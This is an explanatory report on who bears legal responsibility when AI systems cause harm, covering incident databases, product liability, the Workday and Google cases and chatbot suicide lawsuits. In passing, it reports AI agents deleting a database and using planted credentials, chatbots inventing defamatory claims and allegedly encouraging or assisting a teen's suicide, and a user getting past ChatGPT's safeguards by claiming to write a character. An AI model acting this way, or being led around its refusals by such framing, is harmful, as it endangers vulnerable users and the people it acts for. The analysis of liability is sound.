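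This comparison is weaker evidence against the claim that unclear blame weakens regulation than it first appears. If nobody knows who the developer and deployer are, neither can issue a statement, so the responses in those 14 incidents must have come from other people. The figures therefore compare public reaction in one group with a mixture of public reaction and company statements in the other. They do not count investigations, fines or new rules.

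In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of female students had been circulating. The police investigation struggled because officers had not recovered any of the images. Parents organised, a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, and state and federal lawmakers took up proposals to criminalise such images. This incident accounts for 21 of the 163 tagged responses. Richards and colleagues suggest that the victims' lack of legal recourse helped drive the reaction.

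Westfield is good evidence that lawmakers can respond without a named culprit, but the uncertainty there was different from that in the PocketOS case. The perpetrator's identity was unknown, but few people doubted that whoever made and shared the images had done wrong, so lawmakers could define an offence without knowing who had committed it. After the PocketOS deletion, everyone knew which companies were involved but disagreed about what each should have done. Richards and colleagues also note that the debate over deepfakes largely passed over social media companies, whose platforms let people share such images under false names. The public paid more attention to the anonymous maker than to these companies, which it could have identified.

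Where the responsible company was known, existing law seems to have made the difference to whether it was held to account. In seven incidents, users had suffered harm, one organisation was both developer and deployer, and the database recorded a response. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In most of the others, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature. The victim's status may also matter, though the evidence for this is a comparison of only two incidents. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay offended its users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation.

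One pattern does support the claim about unclear blame. Some large technology companies responded publicly to incidents involving language models they had both built and deployed, such as Tay and Gemini. Richards and colleagues found no response from these companies when other businesses had deployed their models, and think that deployment through third parties may have made the companies less accountable. The numbers are again small, and incidents with a known deployer did not always draw a response either. Police use of AI led to wrongful arrests in several incidents, but the only response recorded for government systems was from Detroit, where the police changed their facial recognition rules after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

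How the cases reached the database limits what this evidence proves. Almost all the reports are in English, journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise treats AIM's data as a measure of how press coverage shifts between themes. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems and how often that use does harm. If the reporting bias is stable, it largely cancels out in comparisons between years, but not in comparisons between kinds of incident.

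Selection bias is especially serious for incidents in which the responsible party is unknown. A deepfake may reach the newspapers because parents are demanding a new law, while a similar one that provokes no protest never enters the database. Strong reactions would then be common among these incidents partly because the reactions led to their being recorded. AIID can therefore show that an identifiable company sometimes faces no consequences and that lawmakers sometimes act when nobody can name the culprit, but not how often either happens.

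### Why companies contest blame

The communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory to explain how organisations respond publicly when something goes wrong. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, its central idea is that an organisation's response depends on how much responsibility people attribute to it. Coombs groups the options into three strategies. An organisation can deny the problem, which includes attacking the accuser or blaming a scapegoat. It can diminish its role with excuses or justifications, or it can rebuild its reputation by apologising and paying compensation.

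Rebuilding costs the most, so a company has a reason to dispute the attribution before it considers an apology. This is easier in an AI supply chain, where other parties could plausibly be responsible. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher replied that a third party had supplied the articles and had assured it that humans wrote them. After a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Richards and colleagues found that such statements, given to journalists or regulators on request, often blamed a third party or the user.

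A company that blames a hospital for adjusting its tool badly may be right. But it would have the same incentive to say so if it were wrong, so its statement is poor evidence about the cause. Air Canada followed the same strategy in Moffatt's case when it tried to shift blame to its chatbot.

Popchanovska and colleagues tried to measure how common denial is. They used one news article for each of 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. A language model, GPT-5-mini, searched each article for actions that people or organisations had taken after the incident, and found some in 6,902 articles. The model then gave each of 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response. Twenty-three types came from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, and the researchers added the other nine from the incident reports.

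One category they added, "Avoidance and Denial", received 288 of the 23,994 labels (1.2%). It appeared in 3.3% to 4.4% of the entries, depending on the database, compared with 33.5% to 44.6% for legal, regulatory and enforcement actions. Its only subcategory covers rejecting responsibility, denying that any harm occurred, refusing to act and staying silent about a known problem. A company that blamed its supplier would therefore get the same label as one that never replied, and the study has no separate figure for blame-shifting.

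The true rate of denial is probably higher. Silence seldom produces a news story, and the researchers used only the first article linked to each incident, so they would have missed a denial that came out later. They also meant to count a defence made in court as litigation, so Air Canada's argument to the tribunal would not have been a denial. But they gave the model only the names of the types, not the rules. The denial label was also hard to apply consistently. When two people independently checked 300 entries, one marked 32 as denial and the other 30, but they agreed on only 20.

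We also cannot tell from the high figures for legal and regulatory action whether unclear blame affects the response. Journalists are more likely to report a lawsuit than an internal repair, and Popchanovska and colleagues classified the responses without sorting the incidents by how clear the blame was.

Denial can prolong harm even if it persuades no one, according to an argument drawn from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a matter of control. Regulators need accurate information from companies to constrain them, and a company that denies a problem delays both that information and the correction.

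Denial does not always have this effect. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI said it believed it complied with European data protection law, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored the service only after correcting several of the violations the authority had identified. The authority was dealing with a single company under a law that already applied to it, and could issue the order without waiting for OpenAI to accept blame.

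## Product liability when several parties contributed to the harm

Italy's data protection authority could issue an order to OpenAI before the company accepted any blame. A court that awards compensation must also decide which defendants pay and, in many places, how much each one pays. In the United States, people injured by an AI system rely mainly on tort law, the general law of compensation for wrongs. Negligence, its broadest claim, requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Product liability holds companies responsible for injuries caused by defective products they sell, and for some defects the injured person need not prove carelessness.

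In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain (the deployer) puts a medicines assistant on its website. A small software company (the integrator) built the assistant on a large AI laboratory's language model. A patient asks how much of her blood thinner to take, the assistant's answer is twice the correct dose, and she suffers a serious bleed that costs her $1 million. All three companies contributed to the harm, and each has a reason to blame the others.

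### Whether software is a product

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines a product as tangible property sold commercially. The definition also covers other things that people buy and use in a similar way, but not services. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) says that US jurisdictions typically treat standalone software as a service. That may be changing. In 2025, a federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed.

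When blame is unclear, it matters a great deal whether the law treats the assistant as a product or a service. Every company that sold a product can be liable for the same defect, so the patient need not find out where in the chain the error began, whereas with a service she must prove that each company she sues was itself careless. Some conduct falls outside product liability under either classification, such as a laboratory running an agent only inside its own business, because the laboratory has sold nothing.

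### What counts as a defect

US law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, such as a cracked brake pipe, and the maker is liable for it however careful it was. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Courts commonly apply a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger against the cost and drawbacks of the safer version. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a foreseeable risk.

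The wrong dose is difficult to present as a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the model is the same and the error came from training. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that courts therefore usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects. The patient then has to show what a company should have done differently, much as she would in a negligence claim. Proof that the assistant made a mistake is not enough because, as *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) points out, any AI system makes errors if people use it often enough, and small gains in accuracy eventually cost more than they are worth.

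A patient injured by dosing advice from a pharmacy's AI assistant could propose a safer design for each company involved. The laboratory could have trained its model to refuse dosing questions, the integrator could have made the assistant look up doses in a drug database, and the pharmacy could have had a pharmacist check the replies. Each company can answer that someone else's precaution was cheaper and better. The patient's case is easier in California. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant there shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

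Warnings let companies shift responsibility down the supply chain. If the laboratory told its customers not to rely on the model for dosing, it can blame the integrator, which can cite its own warning to the pharmacy. Herbosch partly accepts this, arguing that if a doctor uses a tool knowing its error rate, it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable. But he would hold users accountable only as far as they can make an informed choice. A pharmacist can recognise a doubled dose but a patient at home usually cannot, so the warning is a better defence against the pharmacy than against the patient.

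### Causation

The patient must next show that the defect caused the bleed. Under the but-for test, this means showing that the safer design would have prevented it. If the laboratory proves that a model trained to refuse dosing questions would still have answered half of them, the laboratory's responsibility becomes doubtful, even though its model wrote the reply.

If the pharmacy had also printed the doubled dose on the label, neither error would pass the test, just as neither token did in the PocketOS example. Many courts then ask whether each error was a substantial factor in the harm, and both can be.

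Courts sometimes require the defendants to prove who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The injured man could not tell whose shot it was, so the California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. This rule would help few people harmed by AI, because it depends on every defendant having been careless. Herbosch notes that it may be unclear whether a harmful output came from poor development or from the ordinary imperfection of a good system.

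### Later acts and component parts

A defendant can admit that it contributed to the harm but argue that a later act broke the legal link. Courts accept such an act as a superseding cause mainly when it was too unexpected for the defendant to have guarded against it. If the pharmacy had ignored written instructions and switched off the integrator's dose check, the integrator could try this argument, though it would struggle if customers often did the same. Prompt injection is a well-known danger, so a company that left its agent vulnerable can hardly call an attack unforeseeable. A superseding cause clears the earlier defendant completely, and many courts prefer to have juries divide fault by percentage now that they can.

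California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, so they cannot treat the AI as a superseding cause on that ground. Air Canada's argument in Moffatt's case, as Rivers understood it, would fail under this statute. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, so the laboratory could blame the pharmacy.

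The laboratory's best defence is probably the component-part rule. Under the Restatement, a company that supplies a part is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the company was substantially involved in fitting it into the finished product and this made the product defective. Otherwise, the maker of the finished product is liable, because a company selling a general-purpose part, such as a valve, cannot check every machine that will contain it.

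A language model is an extremely general-purpose part, so the rule seems to favour developers. But if the laboratory's engineers helped the integrator tune the model for pharmacies, the patient could argue that the laboratory substantially participated in the integration. She could also argue that a model that confidently gives dangerous doses is defective in any product. The first argument depends on dealings between the two companies that she knows nothing about, and for the second she would still have to meet the risk-utility test.

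### Dividing the loss

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame. A Florida jury did so in August 2025 when it found Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash. A plaintiff's own share reduces the award, and in most states a plaintiff who was more than half to blame recovers nothing. When the plaintiff was the system's user, the defendants all have a reason to blame them.

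Suppose the jury finds the laboratory 20% at fault, the integrator 50% and the pharmacy 30%. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from any of them, and the company that pays can claim contributions from the others. The difference matters most if one company cannot pay. The table assumes that the integrator is insolvent and that, under joint and several liability, the other two split its share in proportion to their own fault.

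| Party | Share of fault | Several liability, all solvent | Several liability, integrator insolvent | Joint and several liability, integrator insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Integrator | 50% | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Pharmacy | 30% | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Patient's uncompensated loss | 0% | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |

Under several liability, the patient bears the integrator's half of the loss although she did nothing wrong. Under joint and several liability, the laboratory pays twice its share and could pay more. If it paid the whole award and could recover only the pharmacy's original 30%, it would bear $700,000 of the loss with 20% of the fault. A contractual promise by the integrator to cover the laboratory's losses would not help, because the integrator cannot pay.

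States combine the two systems in different ways. California, for example, applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering. In some states, including Florida, a jury can also assign fault to someone who is not a defendant. If the assistant had copied the dose from an anonymous website and the jury assigned the website 40% of the fault, the patient could collect at most $600,000 under several liability, even if all three companies were solvent.

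Unclear blame costs victims the most under several liability, where each defendant saves money by shifting fault to a party that cannot pay or that nobody can find. Joint and several liability puts that loss on the solvent defendants, who have better records and more money to spend disputing who was at fault.

### When the evidence is only statistical

Sometimes nobody can establish what caused a particular injury, and the only evidence is that an exposure made such injuries more frequent. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 patients bleed after using a sound assistant, and 25 in every 1,000 after using the defective one. The relative risk, RR, is 25/10, or 2.5. Of the 25 bleeds, 15 are extra, so the probability that the defect caused any one of them is 15/25, or 60%. The general formula is:

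Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

A civil claimant has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that the product more likely than not caused the harm. The formula gives a probability of causation of exactly 50% when RR is 2, so courts have often read this standard as requiring an RR above 2. In the second *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* decision (1995), about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects, a federal appeals court wanted evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

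The standard criticism of this reading, from the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, is that the formula counts only the extra cases and misses injuries that would have happened anyway but that the exposure brought forward. If the doubled dose caused the other ten patients to bleed years earlier, it contributed to all 25 bleeds, and the true probability is 100%. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and only if the exposure prevents no injuries and the study is unbiased. An RR of 1.5 gives a probability of 33%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, so an RR below 2 does not prove that the exposure probably did not cause the injury. The formula also gives an average for a group, and the probability for an individual may be higher or lower.

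The experiments on AI agents described earlier allow a similar calculation. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, Qwen3.5-9B used the planted credential about 2.4 times as often as Gemma-4-12B. That gives a probability of causation of about 59%, which would narrowly satisfy a court. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 6.5, so the two models may have been equally risky. A developer's lawyers would also compare Qwen with a riskier model than Gemma, which would lower the probability.

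The evidence about an agent's environment is much stronger than the evidence about its training. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues recreated, the harm was at least 18 times as common with the reported cause as without it, so the probability of causation is at least 94%. This figure is an average over many kinds of incident, but it suggests that a claimant can more easily prove causation against whoever set up the agent's environment than against the company that trained the model.

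A threshold at 2 also distorts incentives. A company whose product always has an RR of 1.8 never pays, although by the formula its product caused at least 44% of the injuries. If the RR is 2.2, the company pays for all of them. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, which multiplies the damages by the probability of causation. At an RR of 1.8, the patient would receive about $444,000 of her $1 million.

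### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 settles several of these questions. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. Software is a product under the new rules, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

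The manufacturer of the finished product is the main liable party. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too, or a warehousing and delivery firm if neither exists. A distributor is liable if it fails to name one of these parties within a month of being asked, and the same rule applies to some online marketplaces. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also counts as its manufacturer.

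The patient could therefore sue the integrator, and the laboratory if its model was defective. The pharmacy would not be liable merely for using the assistant, but it would count as a manufacturer if it put its own brand on the assistant. Otherwise she would have to sue the pharmacy under national fault rules, and the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made that claim easier to prove. The laboratory could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions, a defence similar to the American component-part rule.

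When several companies are liable for the same harm, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. What they owe is not reduced because a third party also contributed, only if the injured person was partly at fault. Had the patient in the earlier example lived in the EU, the anonymous website's role would not have reduced her compensation.

Two further rules deal with missing evidence. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. It must presume causation if the product was defective and such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If technical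 complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but to do so it has to produce the records that would settle the matter. This is a large change for someone in the patient's position, but it does little for businesses, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. PocketOS therefore could not have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database. US product law would have been little help either, since it generally does not compensate purely financial losses.

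### Workday and Google

Claimants have also sued AI companies under laws other than product liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and says he was rejected for all of them. He sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that the discrimination statutes did not cover it.

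Those statutes prohibit discrimination by an employer and define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who do not know this. The lawyer accepted that those employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Without the agency theory, nobody would be liable, and Lin wrote that the theory exists to close this gap. She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantaged protected groups regardless of intent.

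In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she reasoned Workday would be directly liable for its own acts on the employers' behalf, so its liability would not depend on theirs. The lawyers whom Sellers (2026) cites in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* expect the federal employment regulator to also hold employers responsible for a vendor's mistakes.

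No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which Lin provisionally allowed to proceed as a group action in May 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked her on 10 November 2026 to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want. It argues that each customer chooses and configures the features, that two companies built them, and that recruiters make the decisions. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she accepts these arguments, Workday could still be liable in principle, but applicants might have to prove their cases one job at a time, which few could afford.

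Workday also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. In effect, it claims that the relative risk of rejection with a feature on is about 1. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly describe rejections, so their statements cannot show whether the features made rejection more common. Workday's bias-testing data may be better evidence, but the plaintiffs cannot obtain it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

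A Munich court had an easier task because Google both made and operated the system. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two German publishing companies to scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a summary that accused one of them of subscription scams and of operating under shifting names. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the regional court (LG München I, 2026) held Google directly liable because the summaries were its own content. Google therefore could not rely on the protection that EU law gives search engines and hosts for other people's content.

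The court did not let Google shift the blame to the websites that its system summarised or to the users who believed the result. Some of the false claims appeared in no source, and treating the summaries like search results would have left victims without a remedy, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) adds that the judges rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The order is an interim injunction that bans Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awards no compensation, and Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal.

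### Strict liability or negligence

Lawyers disagree about whether AI companies should pay only when they were careless or for any harm their systems cause, a rule called strict liability. Suppose having a pharmacist check every reply from an AI assistant would cost $300,000 a year and prevent one $1 million bleed every five years. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, less than the cost of the check. Under the Learned Hand test, which compares the two, a company that skips the check is not negligent, and the patient bears her own loss. Under strict liability, the company still has no financial reason to buy the check, but it has to compensate her. It also has to include the cost of such injuries in its prices, so fewer people use the assistant if the harm outweighs the benefit.

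Supporters of strict liability argue that developers know most about their systems, can best reduce the risks and can spread the cost through prices. Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil have argued for applying it to dangerous AI, much as American law does to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The American rule does not normally cover activities in common use, so it is hard to apply to a widely used chatbot. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they regard AI as socially useful.

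*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence liability for the general-purpose models that large laboratories build. Its main argument is that such a model benefits many people who never pay its developer, so a company that had to pay for all of the harm but received only some of the benefit might hold back useful systems. Herbosch shares this concern, but would apply strict liability to poor training data by treating it as a manufacturing defect.

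To prove negligence, victims need evidence of what a company did wrong, and the company usually holds that evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule like the one in product liability. If a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claim could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The law professor Anat Lior similarly told Axios that a court could infer fault from the event itself when a self-driving car runs a red light. Under such a rule, the patient's doubled dose might be enough to get her to trial.

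The malfunction rule narrows the gap between the two systems, but neither determines which company is responsible. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to connect her injury to a particular company's product. If all three companies were strictly liable, the court would still have to divide the loss among them. Making only the laboratory strictly liable would end the dispute over that division, but would also give the pharmacy less reason to have anyone check the replies.

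Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. The privilege ruling in *Mobley* gives companies a reason to run their safety tests through lawyers. Haykel discusses two alternatives that rely less on lawsuits. Companies could receive immunity if they accepted outside audits and disclosed more, or a no-fault fund could compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. The fund would pay the patient quickly, but it would give none of the three a reason to be more careful unless each company's contribution rose with the harm its systems caused.

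## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Since 2024, bereaved families have sued the companies behind AI chatbots under these liability rules. Often a single company trained the model, built the app and offered it to the public, so there is less room to argue about which company was at fault. The main dispute is whether the chatbot caused the death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

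Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. He grew attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a federal lawsuit in Florida against Character Technologies, which makes the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

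Google was a defendant because of its history with the founders. They had developed a conversational model named LaMDA there, and according to Garcia, Google had refused to release it to the public, citing its safety policies. The founders left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied that company with computing power, and in August 2024 agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license its model and rehire both men.

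The defendants gave different reasons for denying responsibility. Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's output was speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, that the app was a service, not a product, and that the company had no special relationship with Setzer that would oblige it to protect him. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them and that Garcia had not explained what each defendant had done. Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app and was only an investor and a supplier of services.

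In *Order* (2025), issued in May, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of the claims continue. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence, so she had to treat Garcia's allegations as true and decide only whether they amounted to a valid claim.

Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about its content, since courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. Garcia therefore could not use product liability to complain about what the characters wrote, but she could use it to complain that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report a character or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stammering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.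 Garcia would still have had to prove that link at trial.

Florida law does not normally make anyone liable for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person. Conway nevertheless held that the defendants had a duty because, by Garcia's account, they knew the app's risks when they released it and had therefore created a foreseeable danger that they could control.

One claim against Google depended on whether it had supplied a component part of the app. Conway wrote that it would not have done so if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model, contributed intellectual property and provided specialised chips without which the app could not have existed. Conway held that these allegations were enough to support the claim. She also let Garcia argue that Google had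 knowingly assisted a wrong, because its researchers had warned of dangers in its models and it had tailored its services to Character Technologies. A cloud provider selling the same standard service to everyone would have had a stronger defence.

Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a language model's output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a model express anything. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to the case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* from FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the request.

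Whether the founders would remain in the case was also unsettled. Garcia conceded that their own dealings with Florida were not enough to give the court jurisdiction over them, but argued that they had controlled the company so completely that it was their alter ego. Conway gave her time to look for evidence of this. In August 2025, one founder again asked to be dismissed from the case, and Garcia was still opposing him in December, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

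A month later, on 7 January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and Conway dismissed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that they had 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case for good cause. The companies also agreed to settle similar suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. ABC 17 News quoted a joint statement that credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. In late February, Law360 still described the Florida settlement as pending. By then, no trial had tested Garcia's evidence, and no appeals court had decided whether the chatbot's output was speech.

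Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Investors had valued the company at more than a billion dollars in 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). It later struggled to earn money, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to its failure.

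Florida largely abolished joint and several liability in 2006, so if Garcia had won at trial after the bankruptcy and the jury had assigned most of the fault to Character Technologies, she might have collected little more than Google's share.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding suicidal thoughts to it. Citing his chat logs, his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, helped him with a suicide note and discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but nobody acted. They say the company had removed a safeguard that would have ended such conversations and had cut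 short safety testing to release GPT-4o early.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had found information elsewhere, including on another AI platform. It said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted, and that he had got around its safeguards by pretending to be writing a character. It also said that its terms of use prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm and that, by Adam's own account, people close to him had ignored his cries for help.

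The arguments about his earlier illness and other sources of information concern causation. They could persuade a jury that he would have died anyway, but they are not a complete answer, because the law generally holds a defendant responsible for making an existing vulnerability worse. The arguments that he evaded safeguards and breached the terms amount to a defence of misuse, which works best when a company could not have foreseen the misuse. If OpenAI's software did flag the messages, the company will find it difficult to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. California's AB 316, which bans blaming an AI system's autonomy, rules out neither the causation argument nor the misuse defence.

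The Raines' case is still pending. More than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). California's courts have combined many of the cases there into one coordinated proceeding, and four more plaintiffs sued in San Francisco on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death or physical injury yet.

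### What is known about chatbots and suicide

Chat logs record in unusual detail what happened before a death, but they do not show what would have happened without the chatbot. In his last messages, Setzer asked a character whether he could "come home" to her, and she urged him to. Neither mentioned death. Garcia treats the reply as encouragement to die. The company could have argued that its software was continuing a romantic story and did not detect what he meant. In Adam Raine's case, each side can also cite the logs, which contain both referrals to crisis services and the replies his parents complain of.

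In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 1.2 million people, the figure JURIST gives. The estimate does not measure whether talking to ChatGPT increases their risk of suicide.

The World Health Organization's estimates imply a worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 of them would do so each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the product had no effect. Some of them would have discussed their plans with ChatGPT. A few dozen lawsuits could therefore arise whether it was harmful, harmless or mildly protective.

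In a 2025 study, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it more reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but not to different amounts of use, so the link may exist because lonelier people chatted more. The study did not measure suicide. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can deteriorate during long conversations, and both teenagers had long conversations with their chatbots.

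Chatbots may also have prevented some suicides. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey could not include anyone whose death a chatbot had contributed to, and the researchers could not check what the 30 students would have done without Replika.

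To show that chatbots raise the risk of suicide, researchers would have to compare users with non-users whose mental health was similar before the users began. Otherwise they might only find that distressed people seek out chatbots. Suicide is rare, so the groups would have to be large. At the American rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk would need roughly 170,000 people in each group for a year. To detect a 50% increase, it would need about 560,000. Researchers could study fewer people if they counted suicide attempts or emergency visits, which are more common.

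Companies hold records that would make such a study practical, including how long each person chatted and which version of the product they used. Character.AI also created a natural experiment in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop under-18s from chatting freely with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). If those chats had been increasing self-harm, self-harm should have fallen among the heaviest teenage users relative to other teenagers. Any effect would be harder to see if many of the heavy users switched to another chatbot.

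Courts often look for proof of a doubled risk, but even that proof would concern chatbots in general, while the families mostly complain about particular features. OpenAI's own tests are more relevant to those complaints. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. This is some evidence that a safer design was possible, but the tests measured only replies, and nobody knows how many deaths better replies would prevent.

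### An inquiry and a new law

Public authorities acted without waiting for such evidence. On 11 September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots, including Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. The FTC asked how the companies tested for harm to children, made money from user engagement and enforced their age limits.

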